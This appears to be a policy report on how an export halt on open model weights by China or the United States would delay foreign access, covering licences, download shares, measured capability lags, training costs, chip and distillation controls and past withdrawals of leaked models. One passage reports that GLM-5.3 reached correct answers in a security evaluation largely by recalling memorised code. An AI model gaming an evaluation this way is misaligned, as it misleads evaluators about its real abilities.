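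Moonshot is trying to collect money from companies that host Kimi K3. The model's licence requires any company that sells access to models and earns over $20 million a year to sign a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3. It might not be able to enforce these terms in court, because it is not legally settled who, if anyone, holds copyright in model weights. Such terms remain unusual in China. The Manhattan Institute found that 81 per cent of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters carried one of two permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones.

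Open releases also bring developers strategic benefits beyond sales. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, and better models attract more users. Stanford HAI says the Chinese government's support has also played a substantial part, but warns that this support may not continue and that the companies' business models may not last. Chinese laboratories' willingness to publish is therefore less secure than their record suggests. If several closed their models for commercial reasons, there would be fewer open frontier models even without an export halt, and a later halt would remove fewer.

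Money for training is less of a constraint in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that China's spending on AI infrastructure is only 15 to 20 per cent of the American level, even after an expected doubling to $139 billion in 2026. American companies have the means to replace Chinese open models several times over, but few would profit from doing so.

### Downloads and usage

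The size of China's lead in downloads depends on which models are counted. In the most quoted figures, from Hugging Face (2026), Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads on the site in the year to February 2026 and American models for 36.5 per cent. Lambert and Brand count only about 1,500 prominent language models, leaving out image generators and other types that Hugging Face's total includes. By March 2026 people had downloaded the Chinese models in this set 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. Subtracting the totals of a year earlier gives China about 62 per cent of the downloads in those twelve months and the United States 32 per cent.

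A download here means any request to the server that holds a model's files. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds to the total each time, while a cloud company that copies a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds one. This favours small models, and those with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Kimi K3, the largest open model of its time, had 968,000 downloads when it topped a Hugging Face ranking that summer.

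Small models are also the easiest to replace. Training a model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run. Dozens of organisations could afford that. A halt on frontier weights would therefore barely affect the models behind most of China's lead in downloads, and other developers could supply similar ones if it did.

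The OpenRouter marketplace counts tokens processed, which is closer to actual use of large models. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports that Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion of the marketplace's 172 trillion tokens in the week to 11 October 2026, and American models 19 trillion. That leaves 66 trillion tokens unaccounted for. The top five models, all Chinese, processed 81.8 trillion, so the national totals probably cover only the highest-ranked models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* is consistent with this, reporting that the six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November.

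The marketplace attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily. Its data exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose revenue is about ten times that of the six Chinese firms. Its national totals also combine open and closed models. Lambert and Brand look only at open models, using the ten most popular each month, and find that the Chinese share rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026.

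None of these shares measures how well other developers could replace a supplier. In January 2024, European models, nearly all from Mistral, were the basis for 58 per cent of new derivatives (the fine-tuned and adapted versions that users upload). By February 2026 this had fallen to 4 per cent. Mistral became more capable over that period, and Epoch estimates that it doubled its training compute between Large and Large 2. Its models lost users because Meta and then Alibaba offered better or more convenient ones.

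A developer can also gain users quickly. OpenAI had published no major language model weights for years when it released gpt-oss, yet the 120-billion-parameter version drew 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand expect for a model of its size. If a good replacement for Chinese models appeared, users would probably find it. Usage shares measure how many people would have to switch. Qwen was the basis for 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026, so a halt that included its smaller models would disrupt many projects, even if substitutes existed.

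### One halt in China, another in the United States

The same developers look very different depending on which government imposes the halt.

| Developers that | No halt | China halts | United States halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained a model with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 (Epoch AI) | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| had a model near the open frontier in autumn 2026 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| published weights near that level in 2026 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

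A Chinese halt would leave most of the developers with the largest training runs, but only two of the nine recent publishers of open models, Meta and Thinking Machines. An American halt would remove most of the developers with the largest training runs and leave the other seven publishers. China supplies most of the frontier open models, and most of the closed models that are stronger than these are American.

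The theoretical model can convert the bottom row into waiting times. Suppose each of the seven Chinese publishers would take 12 months on average to release a model comparable to the one withheld, and each of the two American publishers 24 months, with release times exponentially distributed as in the earlier example. The combined rate is 7/12 + 2/24, or two-thirds of a release per month, so without a halt the first comparable release comes after 1.5 months on average. An American halt lengthens that wait by about a week, to 1.7 months, while a Chinese halt lengthens it to 12 months. These inputs are again illustrative, and they do not account for any gap in capability between the withheld model and what Meta or Thinking Machines can build.

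The American laboratories with closed models could shorten the wait even if they were very reluctant to publish. If OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI would each take eight years on average to publish a comparable model, their combined rate would be one release every 24 months. Adding that to the rate of the two American publishers reduces the wait under a Chinese halt from 12 months to eight. Any of the four could also release a model it has already trained, so a policy change at one company could end the delay within weeks.

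A Chinese halt would weaken some apparent alternatives. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models, so their developers count as independent only if they can also train their own base models. An American halt would cause fewer such problems, because the leading Chinese laboratories no longer depend on American weights. If it still allowed remote access, they could also keep training on the outputs of closed American models.

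An American halt would matter more if China later imposed its own, because China's halt would bind the laboratories best able to release comparable models. Under both halts, none of the nine current publishers could release models abroad. Mistral would then be the strongest remaining candidate, but the largest model it trained from scratch and published in 2025 has about a quarter of Kimi K3's parameters.

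## How far open models trail, and how much delay a halt could add

The delay from a Chinese halt depends on how far the remaining open developers trail the Chinese ones. Most published estimates instead measure how far the best open models trail the best closed ones, which are American. In 2026 these estimates ranged from about three months to nine, depending on the test. The same methods can be used to measure the gap between the Chinese developers and the remaining open ones.

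### Measuring a lag in points and in months

Epoch AI measures the gap between two groups of models in both points and months, using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. GPT-4 scored 126 at its launch in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

Epoch estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To test significance, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Under a stricter test that required the open model's score to be higher outright, the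 lag was six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was published on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that level on 18 November 2025, so on the strict test Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. By 28 May it was more than six months behind, only because time had passed. Epoch's average includes this waiting time between releases.

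Measuring the lag only on the days open models are released gives a shorter figure, because it leaves out the time between releases. For each open model, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the time from when a closed model first reached the same score to the open model's release, using the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already had 60. An open model can therefore match a fairly recent closed model and still score well below the current leader.

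Epoch found an average gap of 8 points between January and May, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. The leading score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, so 8 points equals about six and a half months of progress. The same data therefore support a lag of four months or of more than six. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The apparent increase from three months to four is smaller than the difference between Epoch's lenient and strict tests.

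### Estimates for cyber attacks

The most detailed tests of a single skill cover cyber attacks, the risk from open weights that worries governments most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well as a closed model released five months before it.

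AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where an attack requires a long chain of steps. One network has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber attacks. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

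AISI's overall estimate is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. A jump like that immediately widens the gap in points, and later widens the gap measured in months if open models keep improving at their usual pace.

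Two further estimates are in the same range. Lyptus Research compared models by the length of task they could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, and found open models about 5.7 months behind, The Decoder reports. For the leading models, that length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber index.

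Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its work on the subject, lists a similar lag on a very different skill, judging from photographs how far someone has got with assembling IKEA furniture.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict test) |
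| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General index, GLM-5.2 on release | 3.4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture photographs | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The later estimates in the table cover narrower skills, so the table doesn't show that the lag grew steadily through 2026. Even within cyber security, the choice of test can reverse the models' ranking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gives Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3. The model beat the American models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, but trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working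 attack. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and found it far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2.

A high score may also come partly from memory. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Comparing altered code with a remembered original is easier than finding unknown flaws. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it's unclear how much memorisation distorts the comparison between open and closed models.

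Anthropic has suggested a shorter lag. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier, because both can build complete attacks without human help. Counting back Epoch's estimate of six to seven months from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but is less reliable. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, since it sells closed models and presents GLM-5.3 as a dangerous competitor without proper safeguards.

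### The nine-month figure

The longest estimate, nine months, has the weakest basis. Tom's Hardware gave it in November 2026 without naming a source, and it applies only if stronger defences against distillation slow the Chinese laboratories further. The article starts from a lower figure from Mozilla but does not explain how Mozilla arrived at it. It also presents Epoch's estimate of six to seven months as a general gap in intelligence, although that estimate covers only cyber tasks.

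Much of the November coverage goes back to a Reuters report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It reports delays to releases but does not estimate how many months behind Chinese models are. Z.ai had planned to publish its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but one source said it could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expected that gap to grow to twelve or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

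Longer intervals do increase the average lag. If new models arrive at regular intervals and are always equally far behind on release, then

average lag = lag on release + half the interval between releases

A laboratory that is three months behind on release and publishes every six months is six months behind on average. If it publishes every twelve months, the average is nine. Nine months is a plausible worst case for Moonshot, but less plausible for Chinese open models as a group, because Z.ai, DeepSeek and others would publish between Moonshot's releases. Z.ai did so in late November, when it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

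Artificial Analysis changed its index between June and November, so scores from the two months are not on the same scale. It added tests such as one for invented facts, on which Chinese models do poorly. In November, according to Tom's Hardware, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 points and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. That gap of 18 points is twice the 9-point gap in June. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, more than the newer Kimi did in November, and Chinese models are unlikely to have got worse. Some of the increase in the gap presumably reflects real progress by American companies.

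### What a Chinese halt would add

Epoch's data to May 2026 allow a rough estimate of how long foreigners would wait for an equally capable open model from outside China. Kimi K2.6 represents the Chinese open models, with 151.6 points, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the others, with 140.8. Dividing the gap by the yearly rise in the leading score gives

(151.6 − 140.8) ÷ 14.5 ≈ 0.74 years, or about nine months

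A rise of 14 points a year instead of 14.5 gives a delay of just over nine months, and a rise of 15 gives slightly under nine. The scores are much less certain. Epoch gives confidence intervals of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 135.3 to 148.0 for gpt-oss-120b. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap could be about 3 to 20 points, which means a delay of two to 17 months.

Comparing dates gives a slightly longer delay. DeepSeek's updated R1, released on 28 May 2025, scored 142.2, so a Chinese open model had passed gpt-oss-120b's score a full year before Epoch's data end. The two methods give different results because Chinese open models improved more slowly than the overall leaders, gaining only about 9 points between that R1 and Kimi K2.6, while the leaders gained 14 to 15 points a year. Rivals improving at the Chinese models' pace would need about a year to make up the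 difference.

The estimated delay also depends on the choice of gpt-oss-120b, because a stronger non-Chinese open model would shorten it. Google published the weights of Gemma 4 31B in April 2026, but that model has no score on the index. OpenAI chose to publish a model well below its best. Two days after gpt-oss-120b, it launched GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had closed models that scored above Kimi K2.6. The nine-month delay therefore mainly reflects which models American companies were willing to publish, rather than which they could build.

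Meta's decision in October 2026 to publish Muse Spark Open has probably reduced the delay a halt could add. Epoch's data, which run to May, include no score for the open model, but Meta's hosted Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April. If the open model is as good as the hosted one, and Chinese open models have improved by 14.5 points a year since Kimi K2.6, the Chinese models had reached about 160 by the end of November, some 5 points ahead. A halt would then add between four and five months. Tom's Hardware still ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open models in November, which is consistent with a Chinese lead.

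For smaller models, a halt may add no delay. The same article gives 20 points to both Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which people can run locally, and Inkling 2 Mini, a new American model from Thinking Machines. The Chinese model came out several months earlier, but a halt imposed in November would have withheld nothing better than foreigners could get elsewhere, at least until Alibaba's next release.

With a delay of nine months, foreign users would lose nothing at first, but the best open model available outside China would not improve until a non-Chinese developer passed the last Chinese release, about nine months later. Open models would then improve again, but each new level of capability would arrive nine months later than without the halt. In May 2026, users who need their own copy of a model would have been about 15 months behind the best closed model, instead of about six.

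An American halt would have added no delay at the open frontier on these figures, because the Chinese models were already ahead.

### Cheaper training

A delay becomes harder to maintain as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips or better training methods. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and every developer, including the leaders, can reach a higher level with the same budget (the "performance effect").

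Take a training run that costs $100 million, and suppose that the computation needed for the same result falls threefold each year while the price of computation stays the same. The cost after t years is

$100 million ÷ 3ᵗ

which is $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. A developer with $10 million to spend has to wait just over two years. In the meantime, a leader that goes on spending $100 million can do what would have cost $900 million at the start. The smaller developer has reached the old capability, and the leader has moved on.

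The falling cost of training a model with a particular capability limits how long a halt can delay that capability, even if no large company abroad wants to publish. As the cost falls, universities, start-ups and publicly funded projects can afford to train such a model themselves. But a government that kept the halt in place would also withhold each later model, so foreigners could remain behind indefinitely even though every withheld capability eventually reached them.

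Pilz and colleagues expect the developers with the most compute to discover new capabilities first and usually to keep their lead, except on tasks where performance can't improve much further. For example, once a model can translate a document almost perfectly, better models add little, and smaller developers catch up permanently.

Estimates of how quickly the cost falls vary widely, from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table applies three rates to the $100 million run.

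| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | 25 months |
| 10 times | $10 million | $1 million | 12 months |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 7 months |

The low estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, which examined models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. The estimate covers improvements in base training but not in the later training that makes a model good at mathematics or programming.

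The high estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at how much less compute later developers need to reach a benchmark score already achieved. That is closer to the situation of a developer trying to replace a withheld model. But some of the saving depends on the leader's work remaining available, because later developers can learn from the leader's papers and train on its model's outputs. The rate also can't continue for long, since it would mean that a frontier model of 2026 would cost $28,000 to train in 2028, which nobody expects.

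In Epoch's data, the estimated rate at which training compute requirements fall depends heavily on which models are compared. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the original GPT-4, 21 months later and with about a sixth of the training compute. This implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of nearly three a year, or somewhat more given V3's higher score. The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute only three months after Sonnet's release, which would imply a factor of several thousand a year. Methods did not improve that fast, so either DeepSeek already needed much less compute than Anthropic for similar performance, or Epoch's compute estimate is wrong for one of the models. Comparing models from two companies mixes such differences with progress over time.

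Comparing models from a single company avoids part of this problem and shows the performance effect clearly. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 a year later with only about 27 per cent more training compute. DeepSeek therefore kept up with the yearly rise at the frontier almost entirely through better methods, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer.

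Developers outside China could make similar gains, particularly while Chinese laboratories publish their methods. The Chinese draft also covers unpublished training techniques, and enforcing that part strictly could slow the fall in costs abroad. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 3, the $100 million run would cost $16 million after two years instead of $11 million.

Running a model of a given capability also gets cheaper. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

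### Controls on chips and distillation

An export halt keeps finished models in the country. The United States has tried to make Chinese models harder to build by restricting chips, and American companies have tried to block distillation. These measures delay a model for everyone, including Chinese users and foreigners who would use it through an API.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power from data centres outside the United States. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as assumed earlier, 750 of them would take about a year to complete the main training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Below the threshold, a Chinese company could still rent enough computing power for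 experiments and smaller models, but not enough to train a frontier model on a useful schedule, unless it split the work between several providers without being caught.

November's reports attribute a widening Chinese lag to both this rule and the defences against distillation. The rule is unlikely to have caused any lag measured before November, because of its timing. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), so some of the affected computing power may still have been in use when GLM-5.5 missed its November date. Companies did react early. Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four countries in South-East Asia. Those reactions could delay models due in 2027, but they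 can't explain Epoch's October estimate.

Better defences against distillation are a more plausible cause of the delay to GLM-5.5, since they were in place earlier. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, and described how it blocked them. One of Reuters' sources said these defences had partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5, and another said they had slowed Moonshot. All the sources were anonymous, and Chinese companies have reason to blame American restrictions for a late model. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's gains came from its architecture, not distillation.

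Z.ai's plans suggest another explanation for the delay. GLM-5.5 was to have about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4. Larger training runs need more chips and fail in new ways, so a jump of that size could easily have made the model late without any new restriction. Laboratories can also switch to distilling other models when they lose access to one. Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, according to one of the Reuters sources.

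Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation would take effect sooner, slowing intermediate releases that depend on later training, while limits on computing power would mainly affect the base training of new flagships. But Qian, a scholar at the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate that later training will take 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024. If Chinese laboratories make a similar shift, a shortage of chips will slow their intermediate releases too. Qian regards advanced chips and memory as the main constraint on Chinese AI.

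Longer-term evidence does not show that controls on inputs reliably widen the gap. The United States has required licences for exporting H100 chips to China since 2022, yet AISI found that the cyber lag narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. It might have narrowed further without the controls. Renting chips abroad was one way around them, and the new rule is meant to close it. The rule's effect will be easier to judge later in 2027, because it should affect some companies more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind DeepSeek after February, the rule is a likely reason, but if all of them slow down together, a common cause such as distillation would be a better explanation.

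If American restrictions on chips and distillation slow Chinese developers, a Chinese export halt would add less delay. Reuters' source expects Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027, about six months later than its usual schedule. Suppose that non-Chinese open developers would have matched it nine months after the original date. A halt would then delay foreign access by nine months if K4 were on time, but by only three if it were six months late and no better than originally planned. The American restrictions would account for the other six months.

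### Gaps in the lag data

Epoch gives two reasons why its figures may understate how far open models trail. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. Leading American laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased, so those models have no score. AISI's tests may slightly overstate the lag, because AISI did not try special techniques for getting the most out of each open model.

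A lag in months is also a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for a particular purpose. Epoch showed in October that GLM-5.3, though six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, could turn newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with that aim doesn't need the leading model. CAISI judged the earlier GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, a gap that would matter more in an attack on a well-defended target. Makers of security software might find a nine-month delay valuable, though a hospital using a model to summarise its records may not notice it.

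A model's price can matter as much as its score. In AISI's tests, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A user who can afford many attempts may get more from the cheap model than its ranking suggests. A foreign model with the same score as a withheld Chinese model, but ten times the running cost, would not fully replace it.

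The greatest uncertainty is that every measured lag comes from a period when anyone could download the best Chinese weights. Without new ones, the American developers that have relied on Chinese models might improve more slowly, which would make the delay longer than nine months. But the delay could be much shorter if companies like Meta or Nvidia published stronger models once they no longer faced free Chinese competition. Existing data cannot show which effect would be larger, because no major supplier of open weights has yet withdrawn from the market.

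## Past attempts to withdraw released weights or restrict published software

Some companies have withdrawn models after publishing them or tried to recall models that leaked, but usable copies stayed online in every well-documented case. The United States also restricted exports of encryption software for much of the 1990s, even though the methods it used had appeared in journals. That episode is weaker evidence against a halt on frontier weights than it first appears, although opponents of software controls often cite it.

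### Why copies outlast a withdrawal

A copy of a weights file works as well as the original, and nobody needs the developer's help to run it. A developer that deletes its download page removes one source of the file, but anyone who already has a copy can still share it.

People who get a file from a stranger need a way to check that nobody has tampered with it, so platforms and developers often publish a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 formula gives a string of 64 characters, and changing a single weight would give a completely different one. Anyone can compute the hash of their own copy, and if it matches the published one, the file is genuine, wherever it came from. The hash fits in a forum post, so it can easily survive the deletion of the page that first displayed it.

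Peer-to-peer software such as BitTorrent has this check built in. It divides a file into many pieces, each with its own hash, collects them from whichever users are online and discards any piece that fails the check. Users can pass on each piece as soon as they receive it, so a file becomes easier to get as more people want it. If sharing stops, anyone with a complete copy can restart it.

Users also make versions with different hashes. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller but somewhat less accurate. lvwerra (2026), in *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report*, reports 1.79 million downloads for the official compressed copy of one model, Ornith, and notes that official compressed versions of Tencent's Hy3 followed within eleven days. Fine-tuned versions also have different hashes, even though most of their ability comes from the original. A platform that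 blocks a withdrawn file by its hash will miss all of these versions. It can search for the model's name instead, but uploaders can give their copies a different name.

### Leaks from a limited release

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. The largest had 65 billion parameters, and the models beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in one set of tests. A week later, someone on the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, Cox reported in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

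About two and a half weeks after the leak, Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, alleged that a repository called llama-dl hosted the model or helped people download it, and that most or all of the copies other users had made of the repository infringed Meta's rights in the same way. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole group of 403 repositories. Removing them had no effect on the torrent, which no company controlled. In June, two American senators complained in a US Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive that the full model was available to anyone in the world, and asked what Meta had done to limit the damage.

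The leak did not give people the right to build a business on the weights. Ignoring the licence was riskier for a company with investors than for a hobbyist. Meta removed that obstacle in July 2023, when it published Llama 2 under terms that allowed most commercial use.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model known as Miqu. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, later said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had built it on Llama 2, and in some tests it outscored Mistral Medium, then the company's strongest product, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 scored higher.

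The Hugging Face page for Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, was still up in December 2024. Either Mistral never asked for the page's removal or the request failed. But the company kept the uncompressed weights, which are better for further training, and nobody could buy a licence or support for the leaked copy.

Both leaks came from the kind of limited distribution that a strict export halt would still allow. A government that let its laboratories supply weights to approved domestic customers would be relying on every employee of every customer not to leak them. Criminal penalties might deter more people than a research licence did, which may be why Chinese officials discussed making such leaks a national security offence. Penalties would do little to contain a file once it had leaked.

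### Models that their developers withdrew

Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 was the fastest. Its researchers released the model in April 2024 and deleted it within hours because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. The team apologised on X and promised to complete the test quickly, in a post that Android Authority reproduced. Several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

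OctoAI, which sold access to open models, also kept WizardLM-2 available, having put it online just before the withdrawal. It labelled its copy experimental and published its own test results as *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Users who stayed with Microsoft also lost little, because Microsoft's researchers had made WizardLM-2 by fine-tuning Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, and Mistral released its own fine-tuned version the same week.

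In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, from Hugging Face. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Stanford researchers had called it the most popular model for generating explicit images, and that one of them wanted developers to withdraw models capable of producing child abuse imagery. Runway said it was carrying out a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Safety researchers writing in IEEE Spectrum thought their questions to the companies had prompted the removal.

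Volunteers had a copy on the same platform, Hugging Face, by 7 September. The maintainers' page for that copy, *SD v1.5*, shows 2.36 million downloads. People mainly lost a working address, as guides and programs that pointed to Runway's page now led to an error message. In *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user who could no longer reach the licence form asked for help, and another user directed them to the copy.

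In 2025 Microsoft withdrew part of VibeVoice-TTS, a tool that can synthesise up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. It removed the code eleven days after the release on 25 August, explaining that people had used the tool in ways it had not intended. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) still links to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, although the company has disabled the demonstration. Microsoft also withdrew the larger seven-billion-parameter version, but someone had uploaded a copy the day before. *vibevoice-models*, a collection of the weights, lists that copy under the original MIT licence, which permits sharing.

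The maintainers of that collection claim that Microsoft's safeguards are built into the weights and survive in the copies. The safeguards they list include a spoken announcement, a hidden watermark and a log of users' requests. The log, at least, cannot survive, because it requires a server that records requests, and users who run the model on their own machines send Microsoft nothing.

Announcing a removal in advance gives users time to save copies. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the image-model sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and gave uploaders a short notice period. Users organised an archive, and more than 5,000 of the banned models ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A similar case may have occurred in July 2026, when Microsoft reportedly deleted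 the official pages for Mage-Flow, an image model, while converted copies stayed up. The source, Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, is a short digest that lists no references.

### What a withdrawal still changes

In July 2026, before China published its draft, Graham Webster wrote in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that he expected no practical effect if Chinese laboratories had to withdraw models they had already released, because copies would remain online. He thought companies might still delete the files from the main platforms to comply formally. The draft later exempted public technology, which made such deletions unnecessary.

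Webster is right about determined users, but a withdrawal can still matter to others. A large platform offers search, fast downloads and often a hosted version that needs no installation. When it removes a model, casual users may not look for it elsewhere. Platforms do not enforce their rules evenly. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyber attacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, and many were still there in November.

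Legal pressure works on people a company can identify. In May 2026, the open-source software project Heretic received a legal notice from Meta about its altered versions of Llama and deleted them from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Meta could not have sent such a notice to an anonymous torrent user. Permissive licences, which most large Chinese models carry, weaken this pressure further because they let people who already have a model keep sharing it.

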